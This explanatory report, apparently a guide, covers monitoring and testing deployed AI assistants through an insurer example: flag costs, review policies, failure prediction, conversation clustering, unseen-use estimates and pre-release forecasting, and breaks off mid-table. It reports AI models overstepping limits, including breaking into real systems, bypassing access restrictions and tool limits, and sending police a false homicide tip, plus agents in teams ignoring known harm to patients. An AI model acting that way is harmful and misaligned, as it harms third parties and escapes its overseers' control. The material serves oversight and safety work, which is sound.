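The best response to a flag depends on the costs of an error, a delay and a needless refusal. If the insurer's detector catches 80% of errors and has a 10% false-alarm rate, about 34 of every 100 flagged answers are wrong at the insurer's base error rate of 6%. The table adds invented costs. Using a clerk costs £5 for the work and £2 for the customer's wait, and a refusal costs £12 because the customer then has to phone or gives up.

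| Response to a flag | Cost of work, delay or refusal | Wrong answers still relied on, per 100 flags | Total per flag if an error costs £20 | If it costs £100 | If it costs £1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver unchanged | £0 | 34 | £6.80 | £34 | £340 |
| Add a warning | £0 | 24 | £4.80 | £24 | £240 |
| Use a stronger model | £0.10 | 12 | £2.50 | £12.10 | £120.10 |
| Pass to a clerk | £7 | 2 | £7.40 | £9 | £27 |
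| Withhold | £12 | 0 | £12 | £12 | £12 |

A stronger model is the cheapest choice for a question about opening hours, where an error might cost £20. The clerk is cheapest for an ordinary question about cover, where an error might cost £100. If a customer asks whether she can cancel her other home policy, the assistant should decline to answer, because an error could cost £1,000 or more. The insurer therefore needs a rule for each subject, and it should replace the invented numbers with measured ones, especially the share of errors that remains after each response.

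### How much work the flags create

When 6% of the assistant's answers are wrong, this detector flags 1,420 answers a day. If a clerk needs three minutes to check each one, that is 71 hours of work. Reducing the error rate to 2% would lower this to 1,140 flags, or 57 hours. Errors would fall by two-thirds but the work by only a fifth, because most of the remaining flags are false alarms. Clerks would spend about 21 minutes for each error they find, compared with 9 minutes before.

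Even a small shortage of staff creates a growing backlog. If 1,140 customers' flags arrive each day, eight clerks who each read flags for seven hours a day can handle 1,120. The other 20 customers would be left waiting, and after 50 days the backlog would be 1,000.

Two models with the same accuracy can need very different amounts of review. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present a method from Scale AI for choosing a review policy. The method looks for the cheapest policy that meets a reliability target, then tests that policy unchanged on new cases. They tried it on 750 medical audit cases, in which an agent reads a patient's record and answers a question such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. The agent also states its confidence, and the policy determines which answers go to a clinician.

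Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%. At the insurer's volume, GPT-5.4 would require 960 more reviews a day, or 48 more hours of work.

Both figures are surprisingly high. If clinicians corrected every error they saw, reviewing a random 12% of cases would raise GPT-5.4's accuracy to 76%. Part of the gap probably comes from the safety margin needed to pass a statistical test on new cases. The rest may come from imperfect reviewers or from confidence scores that sort the answers poorly.

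### Whether people act on warnings

At a 2% error rate, a clerk who dismissed every flag without reading it would be right 86% of the time, so clerks can easily get into the habit of dismissing flags, including valid ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed valid flags from the automated monitors that look for flaws in the simulated tasks used to train its models. As a result, flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic doesn't say how many times this happened. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

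Warnings can also make people trust unflagged answers too much. Suppose customers normally check one answer in ten against their policy, so they find 60 of the day's 600 errors. The insurer then adds a warning to flagged answers, which include 480 of the errors. If customers take the lack of a warning as approval and stop checking unflagged answers, they must check 12.5% of the flagged ones to find as many errors as before.

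Showing the detector score itself could be worse, because customers would probably mistake a score of 0.7 for a 70% chance of error.

The insurer can test how its own customers and staff react. It could show warnings to a randomly chosen half of its customers and compare how many in each half open the policy document. For clerks, it could add answers with known errors to a practice queue and flag half of them. If each half contained 100 errors and clerks caught 80% of the flagged ones but only 60% of the unflagged ones, that would be clear evidence of over-reliance. A difference between 80% and 75% could easily be chance.

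### How small errors add up in a long task

An error rate of 2%, the insurer's target for single answers, is far too high for the steps of a long task. If an agent takes 50 steps, each with a 98% chance of being right, and the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are right is:

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

For the whole task to succeed 98% of the time, the agent could make only about one error in 2,500 steps.

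Independence is a rough assumption, because errors tend to cluster. If the assistant opens the wrong customer's policy in step 3, many later steps will also be wrong, but only one task fails. Some tasks are harder than others. If half of the tasks have no errors and the other half have a 96% success rate per step, the average per step is still 98%, but 56% of the tasks succeed. An agent may also notice a mistake and repair it. If it repaired half of its errors, about 61% of the tasks would succeed. But agents may make more errors as the record of a task grows, so an error rate measured on short tasks can be too low for long ones. The insurer should therefore measure how often whole tasks succeed instead of calculating it from single steps.

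False alarms also accumulate. If a detector with a false-alarm rate of 10% checked every step, only about 0.5% of faultless 50-step tasks would finish without a flag, so stopping the agent at every flag would interrupt nearly every task.

### Where to check an agent's work

The insurer can avoid most of these interruptions by running the strictest check only before steps that nobody can undo, such as paying a claim or sending an assessor. In this check, a program compares the proposed command with the customer's record and the insurer's rules, and sends it to a clerk for approval if anything is doubtful. Steps that only read data can run without approval.

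Anthropic installed a check of this kind for its cybersecurity tests after its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A classifier looks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. If it finds either, it blocks the action before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also recommends stating the permitted targets and actions in every prompt and giving the monitor the same description. It advises phrasing limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). In the earlier incidents, it had told its models they had no internet access when they did.

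Some errors show up only in the full record of steps so far. For example, opening a claim on a motor policy is a normal step, and so is booking an assessor to look at a kitchen. Only a check that reads both steps would find that they don't belong together.

A check on the final result compares the state of the claims database with what the customer asked for. It can find a missing step, which checks on individual actions would miss, but it comes too late to stop a payment.

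An operator can test these checks on old records only in some cases. Chatrath and colleagues point out that a program can replay saved records if people review only finished work. But if a person intervenes during a task, the agent's later steps change, so the operator has to run or simulate the task again.

### Predicting failure from an unfinished record

An early prediction of failure would let the insurer hand a task to a clerk before the agent did any damage. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) trained a small network to make such predictions. Its inputs are the agent's actions and the environment's responses, but not the agent's written reasoning, which added no useful information.

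For each task, the network needs some earlier attempts labelled as successes or failures. It converts each attempt into a list of 128 numbers, then averages the lists for successes and failures separately. It converts the new attempt the same way and predicts the outcome whose average is closer.

Gill and colleagues had three models attempt each task 50 times. The tasks came from tests of customer service, calling software functions and medical diagnosis. The network reached an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.95 on complete records of tasks it hadn't seen in training.

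For unfinished records, they stopped an attempt once the predicted chance of success rose above 90% or fell below 10%:

| Test | Attempts stopped early | Correct predictions among those | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 45% | 84% | 20% |
| Calling functions | 37% | 90% | 16% |

Of 100 customer-service attempts, the network would predict the outcomes of 45 early and get about 7 wrong. On medical diagnosis, its early predictions were close to chance. The researchers wanted to save computing time when training agents, where an occasional wrong prediction does little harm. A wrong prediction would annoy a customer more if it led the insurer to stop a task that was going well.

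The method carried over fairly well to new models. When the network was trained on records from one model, its AUROC on the other models averaged 0.795. Training on records from two models raised this to 0.835, compared with about 0.86 for models included in the training. But on a new benchmark, the trained network did no better than an untrained network of the same kind, and sometimes worse. Training on more benchmarks didn't help. A network trained on customer-service records could therefore be useless for a different kind of work.

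The experiment also left out every task that a model always completed or always failed in ten trial attempts. If the assistant books the wrong type of assessor every time, there are no successes to compare with, so this method can't help. The insurer would also have to decide which customers' requests count as the same task, because no two burst-pipe claims produce exactly the same record.

### A false police tip that nobody noticed for ten weeks

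An incident at Anthropic shows how long a wrong action can go undetected. On 18 July 2026, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 was running an automated test in which it made up tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page was about a real unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The model submitted an invented witness account of someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of the killer.

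Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But "the instructions did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A list of forbidden actions allows any action left off it. If the test had instead required approval for anything that sends data to a website, a person would have seen the tip before the police received it.

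Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. The tip had gone to spam and no detective had followed it up, but the police called the delay "unacceptable".

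Two days later, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Besides the form, it describes models that used a software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a fee or access token, and used link-shortening services to get around a tool's limits. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal real-world impact.

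One likely reason for the delay is that Anthropic monitored only some high-risk tests in real time. For most tests, it ran automated reviews on a sample of the records afterwards. A review that covers 1% of the records has a 99% chance of missing an action that happened once.

Searching more records helps only if they include the relevant ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 records for cases in which models had broken into real systems. The search found three incidents but missed a set of records containing a fourth, from January, which the company discovered in August. Anthropic then searched 481 million records. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. People would have needed 460,000 hours to review them at three minutes each.

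The larger search found no further incidents of similar or worse severity. Anthropic published that result on 9 September, almost three weeks before it found the police tip. It considers the tip much less serious than the break-ins, so the two findings don't contradict each other. But finding no more failures of one kind is poor evidence about other kinds.

Before publishing the October report, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It plans to keep access off until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The incidents also led to a White House directive telling AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

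### Why teams of agents check less

Some operators divide a task among several agents. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that a team can notice fewer errors than a single agent. They compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to find at least 95% of the sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both.

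The teams' programs found a smaller share of the sepsis cases. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, about 35 for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 1 to 5 for the other two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. An operator therefore can't predict how a team will behave on one task from its behavior on another, or from tests of a single agent.

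To find the cause, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the records of each run and note whether any agent had tested the complete program, discovered harm to patients and tried to fix it. Agents in teams often kept to their own part of the work, even when they saw a problem that an agent working alone would have fixed.

A regression estimated how much of the gap these behaviours explain. Averaged over the models, the share of sepsis cases found was 24 percentage points higher for a single agent than for a team. Accounting for testing reduced this gap to 18 points, adding discovery reduced it to 17, and adding attempts at a fix reduced it to 4. By this measure, failing to act on a known problem mattered more than failing to look for one, although each factor's share depends partly on the order in which the factors were added.

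The evidence is limited to Anthropic models, and on the news task the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of them. Sonnet 4.6 was also given the result of each run before labelling it, which could exaggerate the link, though it had to support its labels with quotations.

Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some teams a little. Making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and letting it change any file worked better, raising the share of sepsis cases found by 26 percentage points over an ordinary team. Adding a written safety specification from the manager raised the gain to 32 points.

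If the insurer used separate agents to read the policy, open the claim and book the assessor, it should therefore make one of them responsible for the whole case. That agent needs access to the full record and the power to stop a booking.

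## Finding unplanned uses and testing in unfamiliar environments

An operator can't write a test for every use that nobody foresaw, but it can search its own records for such uses and estimate how common the undiscovered ones are. It can also measure how much worse the system performs when its environment changes.

### Grouping real conversations by purpose

At one minute per question, clerks would need 167 hours to read a day's 10,000 questions. A program can group the questions first, so people read only a description of each group. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to do this with conversations on its chat service.

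A language model first summarises what each user wanted, leaving out personal details. A second program turns the summaries into embeddings and groups similar ones. Another model then gives each group a title and a short description, and the program arranges the groups in a hierarchy. An analyst can browse from broad subjects to narrow ones without first deciding what to look for.

In a test with 19,476 artificial conversations, the system assigned 94% to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are messier, and Tamkin and colleagues treat the groups as leads to investigate, not as findings. Grouping 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024, so grouping a month of the insurer's questions would cost about $150.

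Grouping conversations can also show where a filter fails. For each group, Tamkin and colleagues compared how often Anthropic's safety filters flagged the conversations with how concerning a model rated them. The filters wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The insurer could likewise compare its scope filter's decisions with clerks' judgements for each group.

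The method is bad at finding rare uses because the system protects privacy by discarding groups with too few conversations or accounts. Tamkin and colleagues say it isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz found in *CLIOPATRA* (2026) that such systems can leak personal information despite layered but informal privacy protections. *Urania* (2025) offers a formal guarantee, differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect the output. But that limit hides a use that occurs in only one conversation, so the insurer can't expect strong privacy and a complete list of rare uses from the same tool.

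In August 2026, Anthropic reported on a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation group METR each used the system to study about 250,000 conversations. The samples excluded conversations from Anthropic's business and API customers, so the insurer can't learn from them how people use an assistant like its own and has to group its own records.

### What practitioners told NIST

Companies could also learn from one another's failures, but the records are patchy. Rao and colleagues examined this problem in their March 2026 report on monitoring, NIST AI 800-4. Their center is part of NIST, the US standards institute. They held three workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and with specialists from more than ten federal agencies. They also reviewed 87 papers, starting with 23 and adding others from citations and attendees' suggestions. Two reviewers then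 sorted the workshop comments by topic.

Attendees wanted to know how to tell when a model has become stale. They lacked agreed baselines, thresholds for deciding when performance has changed too much, and guidance on what to do after finding an anomaly.

Attendees also said that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, and that companies have little incentive to report their own failures. Incident databases each use their own criteria, and a wrong flood limit that costs one family £5,000 may never appear in any of them. Asking users directly also introduces bias. One attendee expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy.

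This is good evidence that practitioners lack an agreed method for tracking unforeseen outputs and drift. Rao and colleagues collected opinions and published work but did not test any monitoring tools, so their findings don't establish how often either problem occurs.

### Hazard analysis and exploratory testing

Safety engineers use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to look for hazards before launch. For each action a system can take, they ask how harm could result if the system fails to take it, takes it when it shouldn't, takes it too early or too late, or stops it too soon.

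For the insurer's booking command, the assistant might fail to send an assessor to a house with a dangerous ceiling, send one to the wrong address, or send one before the customer has agreed to a time. The last case would lead the insurer to check whether the tool still holds each visit as a draft, which is what the software update changed. The analysis covers only the actions on the engineers' list, so it works better for an agent's few commands than for the wide range of questions people can ask.

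Exploratory testing starts without a list. The insurer could ask 20 employees from other departments to bring a problem from their own lives and spend an hour with the assistant. People who didn't write the scope are more likely to ask something its authors never considered.

A language model can simulate thousands of customers at little cost, each with a different situation, language and goal. These simulated customers will probably resemble one another more than real ones do, so the insurer should base them on groups of customers in its own records. The insurer should also run these tests on a copy of its systems, because the false police tip came from an automated test on live websites.

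### Estimating the share of unseen uses

Suppose clerks sort 5,000 randomly sampled conversations into kinds of use, such as "asks about the flood limit" or "wants help with a lawyer's letter". They find 40 kinds that appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the share of future conversations that will be of a kind not yet seen is:

M ≈ N₁ / N = 40 / 5,000 = 0.8%

Here N is the number of conversations in the sample and N₁ is the number of kinds that appear once. This works because a conversation whose kind appears only once would have been of a new kind to someone who had seen only the other 4,999. That is true of 40 of the 5,000 conversations, so about 0.8% of further conversations should be of a new kind as well.

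*How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains that estimating each kind's probability from how often it appears would give every unseen kind a probability of zero. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), I. J. Good published the better method in 1953 and largely credited Alan Turing with the idea. Turing had a simple justification for it, but Good later forgot the details.

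The estimate's margin of error depends on how cautious the operator wants to be. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee that holds for any mix of uses. With a probability of at least 1 − γ:

|M − N₁/N| ≤ 1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / N)

For 5,000 conversations and 95% confidence, the margin is 7.2 percentage points, so the insurer could be sure only that the unseen share is at most 8%. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 257,000 conversations. A common approximation for large samples is much less cautious. It also uses N₂, the number of kinds that appear exactly twice:

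margin ≈ 1.96 × √(N₁(1 − N₁/N) + 2N₂) / N

If 15 kinds appeared twice, the margin would be about 0.3 points.

Both formulas assume that the conversations are independent and come from the same mix as future ones. Real use often breaks these assumptions. Anthropic (2026) found that work-related requests to Claude fall at weekends, so a sample from one Tuesday would contain too many of them. If one customer asks about her beehive three times, beehive questions no longer count as a kind seen once, and the estimate comes out too low. Sampling one conversation per customer avoids this. *Just Wing It* (2024) notes that researchers have studied the estimator much less for sequences in which each item depends on the one before.

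The result also depends on how finely the clerks divide the kinds. If "beehive blew over" and "trampoline blew over" each appear once, they add two to N₁, but if both are counted as "garden objects", that kind appears twice and adds nothing. The clerks need to set the sorting rules before they count. They can't take N₁ from a system like Anthropic's, because it discards the smallest groups, which the formula needs.

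For the insurer, 0.8% is about 80 conversations a day. The estimate doesn't measure harm, since it counts a harmless question about a telescope the same as one that leads a customer to cancel her only cover. It also doesn't show whether the assistant would answer correctly. A dangerous request that comes up once in 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of not appearing in the sample, although the insurer would receive it about every ten days.

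### Holding out whole domains

Since the insurer can't collect examples of unseen uses, it can treat a known use as unseen. It could choose its example answers, train its probe and set its cut-off using only home and motor questions, then measure the error rate on travel questions. Repeating the test with home questions held out, and then with motor questions held out, would show whether the error rate for travel is unusual.

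Held-out questions have to differ enough from the rest to test a model on something unfamiliar. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues, 2026) examined ALFWorld, a text game with six types of household task. The game's official "unseen" test contains new tasks of the same six types. After ordinary training, a small open model completed 94% of them, more than the game's scripted expert (90%). A high score on such a test shows that the model can handle another example of a familiar task.

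Ferraz and colleagues trained models on some types of task, such as cleaning an object, and tested them on others, such as heating one. But they trained on the easier types and held out the harder ones, so if a model does worse on the held-out tasks, the cause could be difficulty, unfamiliarity or both. Holding out each type in turn would help to separate the two.

### Changing one condition at a time

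A controlled test repeats a set of questions or tasks with one condition changed. The insurer could put 200 questions to the assistant in English and then in Polish, or run the same 200 tasks with the old and new booking tools. If it changed both the language and the tool at once, it couldn't tell which had caused any extra errors.

Some failures appear only when conditions combine. Five conditions with two settings each have 32 combinations, but six well-chosen ones include every pair of settings.

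Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, tested agents twice on the same 496 tasks, changing only the tools available. The tasks came from seven public benchmarks covering search, programming, reasoning and tool use. In the first run, each agent had only the tools meant for its task. In the second, called General AgentBench, it had the tools for all the tasks and had to choose among them.

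GPT-5's average score fell 23%, from 60.9 to 47.1. The reported falls for the ten models ranged from 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 31% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The reported averages don't quite match the seven scores they are based on. A plain average of those scores gives falls of 1% for Sonnet, 25% for GPT-5 and 29% for Gemini, so the gap between models may be wider than reported.

On one customer-service benchmark, GPT-5's score fell from 60% to 32% when it had a full set of tools instead of only the necessary ones, while Sonnet's fell only from 49% to 48%. An insurer that compared the two models using only the necessary tools would have chosen GPT-5, which did worse with the full set. Extra tools sometimes helped. Sonnet's score on one search benchmark rose from 16% to 23%, probably because it could query specialised databases as well as search the web.

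The software around the model can matter as much. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 94 tasks from seven companies that use agents in their main business. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64 out of 100 in Anthropic's Claude Code and 53 in OpenAI's Codex. The insurer should therefore repeat its tests after updating this software, even if the model stays the same.

### Removing tidy inputs and ready-made tools

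Test questions are usually clearer than real ones. *AgentGym2* (Xi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents 437 tasks that keep the complications of real use. Files contain irrelevant material, agents have to find specialised tools online, and some requests include details that the user misremembers. In one, a user looking for a Japanese cartoon describes several of its features wrongly.

For some of the tasks, the researchers also made a tidy version, so they could measure the effect of each difficulty separately. The table shows the share of tasks completed:

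| Difficulty | GPT-5, tidy version | GPT-5, realistic version | Gemini 2.5 Pro, tidy version | Gemini 2.5 Pro, realistic version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important facts are inside files | 61.7% | 49.6% | 33.3% | 18.7% |
| The agent has to find the tools | 53.6% | 46.8% | 33.3% | 26.9% |
| The request contains false details | 48.2% | 40.7% | 27.8% | 25.0% |

GPT-5 had the best overall score, 46%. The models tested date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them, so the drops in score are more informative than the scores themselves, though the drops may also be smaller now.

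The insurer could make similar pairs from its own graded questions. In the tidy version, a customer gives her policy number and the date of the damage. In the realistic version, she sends a photograph of the wrong page and mistakenly dates the storm a week too early. An assistant that checks the date would pass both versions.

### Inventing environments with unfamiliar rules

A model may do well in a new environment because it already knows how similar environments work. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *Learn2Play Bench* by designing 20 text games with hidden and sometimes absurd rules. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, while hard work doesn't. Agents get five or ten attempts at each game and can use what they learned in earlier attempts.

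The results include models from the autumn of 2026:

| Player | Average of best attempts | Average of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 |
| Best human in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 |

The human row overstates typical human performance because it combines the best of 21 to 30 students in each game. The last column matters more to an operator, because a customer, unlike a player, can't start over after a bad attempt. Opus 5.5 outperformed even the selected humans on that measure.

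The researchers also tested whether agents could transfer what they had learned. In ten games, they changed the characters, objects or layout between attempts but kept the underlying rule. Claude Sonnet 5's average improvement per attempt fell from 4.9 points to 2.2, while Opus 5's fell only from 4.1 to 3.5. Some agents remembered which menu position had worked but not why, so they kept choosing it after the menu had changed.

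An agent can also complete a task without learning much about its surroundings. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests this with Task2Quiz, which generates text-game worlds. Agents first carry out tasks such as fetching an object from a locked room, then answer questions about where things are, how rooms connect and which key fits which lock. The test includes 30 worlds and 1,967 questions.

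GPT-5.1 completed 69% of the tasks but answered only 50% of the questions correctly. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, completed 34% of the tasks and answered 59% of the questions correctly. Part of Qwen's lead on the questions may come from the scoring. If an agent never saw the evidence for an answer, the correct response is that it can't know, and an agent that explores less gets more of these questions.

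Another model, GLM-4.6, completed every task in worlds of three to five rooms but far fewer in worlds of 16 to 20, while its quiz score stayed fairly stable. Task success alone therefore can't show whether an agent understands a new environment. After a test booking, the insurer could ask its assistant whether the visit is now a draft or final. A wrong answer would reveal a risk even if the booking was correct.

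### Why "unseen" is hard to establish

Language models learn from much of the public internet, and their developers rarely publish a full list of the training data. A question that a clerk writes today may closely resemble one posted on a consumer forum in 2019, and a search for the exact wording would miss the match. The tasks in General AgentBench come from public benchmarks, so only the combination of tools was new, and the models may have seen some of the tasks in training.

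Even an invented environment stops being unfamiliar once somebody publishes it. Later models may train on the games or on discussions of them, so a higher score could reflect memory instead of a better ability to learn.

The control tests in Learn2Play Bench give some evidence that agents learned during the games. With complete records of earlier attempts, Kimi K3 improved by 16.9 points from its early attempts to its late ones, and Opus 5 improved by 11.4. When Li and colleagues erased the record between attempts, Kimi K3 improved by only 0.3 points and Opus 5 got 5.1 points worse, so most of the improvement must have come from the records. Knowledge the agents had before the games may still have helped on the first attempt.

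The insurer can use the same idea by writing a fictional policy that contradicts normal practice. It might cover theft only from unlocked cars and apply the limit before the excess. If the assistant answers that the car must be locked, it is relying on how policies usually work rather than on the one it was given. The insurer should keep these policies private and change the rules from time to time.

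### Gates and chains on the road

In physical environments, even ordinary objects can expose a gap in testing. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, recalled the software in 1,212 vehicles because some had hit gates, chains and similar barriers. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), from the US vehicle safety regulator NHTSA, gives Waymo's own account of the recall.

NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 and cited seven such collisions, the first from December 2022. Waymo later reported nine more. Nobody was injured. Waymo says it had already identified the problem and was working on updates when the investigation began. It released the main update in November 2024 and had installed it in every vehicle by 26 December, more than two years after the first collision. The formal recall followed in May 2025.

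The report attributes the collisions to how the software detected the gates and chains or how it responded to them. Gates and chains would be easy to add to a test list, but a test that covered only detection could have missed part of the problem.

In April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi detected possible floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in anyway. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo further limited where and in what weather its vehicles were approved to drive that same day, before it had a permanent fix.

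A fix for one version of a problem may not work for another. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six occasions in April 2026 when Waymo vehicles drove past ramp-closure signs into planned motorway construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had improved how the vehicles handled closures, but on 18 May, seven vehicles near San Francisco drove between the cones into lanes under construction. After correcting a wrong answer about river floods, the insurer should likewise test questions about burst drains, rising groundwater and water that comes through the roof.

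## Predicting failure rates before release

Suppose the insurer wants to replace the model behind its assistant. Before customers start using the new model, the insurer needs to know how often it will fail. The simplest evidence is a long run of tests without a failure.

### What a run of passed tests supports

If a system fails each test with probability p and the tests are independent, its chance of passing all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a perfect run is:

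p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the new assistant makes 3,000 test bookings without a mistake, the insurer can be 95% confident, by the exact binomial bound, that the assistant's failure rate is at most about 0.1%. But that rate would still mean 1,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 3 million tests without a failure.

The same arithmetic gives the number of tests needed to find a rare failure. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, calculate that a failure with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 samples.

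The tests must be independent and resemble real use. If the insurer writes 100 questions in 30 wordings each, it has 3,000 tests. But if the wording hardly affects the result, they provide little more information than 100 tests, and the bound on the failure rate is about 3%.

The tests also need to use the same sampling settings as the live system. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always output the most probable next token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled tokens at random and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them.

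### Why hard questions give the wrong frequency

Testers often collect questions that earlier models got wrong, because good models pass easy questions too often to show any difference between them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes scores on such a set, with a warning that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

Such a set can even make a new model look better when it isn't. Suppose the insurer's old and new models are each wrong on 6% of questions, but their errors are unrelated. On a test made up only of questions the old model got wrong, the old model scores 0% and the new one about 94%, yet customers would get as many wrong answers as before.

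Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared OpenAI's hard prompts with what happened in ChatGPT after each release. Three of their comparisons show how far apart the two can be:

| Kind of unsafe reply | Models compared | Share of hard prompts failed | Rate in real use, per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with non-violent crime | GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | 7.7%, then 0% | 13.2, then 11.4 |
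| Sexual content | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | 6.6%, then 3.9% | 53.0, then 88.7 |
| Extremism | GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | 0%, then 0% | 0.8, then 4.6 |

GPT-5.4 passed every hard prompt about non-violent crime, but its failure rate in real use was only slightly lower than its predecessor's. Scores can also fall for reasons unrelated to safety. OpenAI traced a low GPT-5.5 score on hateful content to requests for translations, which its policies allow.

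### Simulating a release with real conversations

In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, which replaces hand-picked prompts with a random sample of real conversations. It has five steps:

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
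3. Run an automated audit that searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour nobody is tracking yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list and freeze the grading instructions. The share of replies that show each kind of misbehaviour is the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Keeping the graders unchanged makes the forecast and measured failure rates comparable, but the two rates can match even if both are wrong, because the graders can make the same mistakes both times.

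Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business and API customers and any conversation with an attached file, so the results don't cover assistants like the insurer's. GPT-5 graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, ranging from hateful content to lying about tool use.

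The researchers registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The most basic question for a release decision is whether a problem will become more or less common. Over three releases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the hard prompts in 7.

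Three of the six wrong predictions from the hard prompts concerned extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so they showed no difference between models. The simulation got all three right, but its forecasts for extremism were at most 1.9 per 100,000, or only a handful of replies in samples of about 200,000. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7 of 10, a difference that could easily be chance.

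OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports 60 forecasts, covering 20 kinds of misbehaviour in each of three releases. The correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median error was a factor of 1.5. If the real rate were 10 per 100,000, a forecast with this error would be 15 or about 7.

The correlation is weak evidence that the simulation forecasts well. Some kinds of misbehaviour are 100 times as common as others, so any forecast that gets their rough order right will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that GPT-5.2's rates would stay the same.

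Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat this simple assumption. They scored each forecast p against the K bad replies found among N real ones:

penalty = −(K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)) / N

The penalty is smallest when p equals the observed rate. The simulation had the lower penalty for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average penalty was slightly higher, so there was no evidence of an overall advantage (p = 0.66). A few large hits and misses had most of the influence on the average:

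| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
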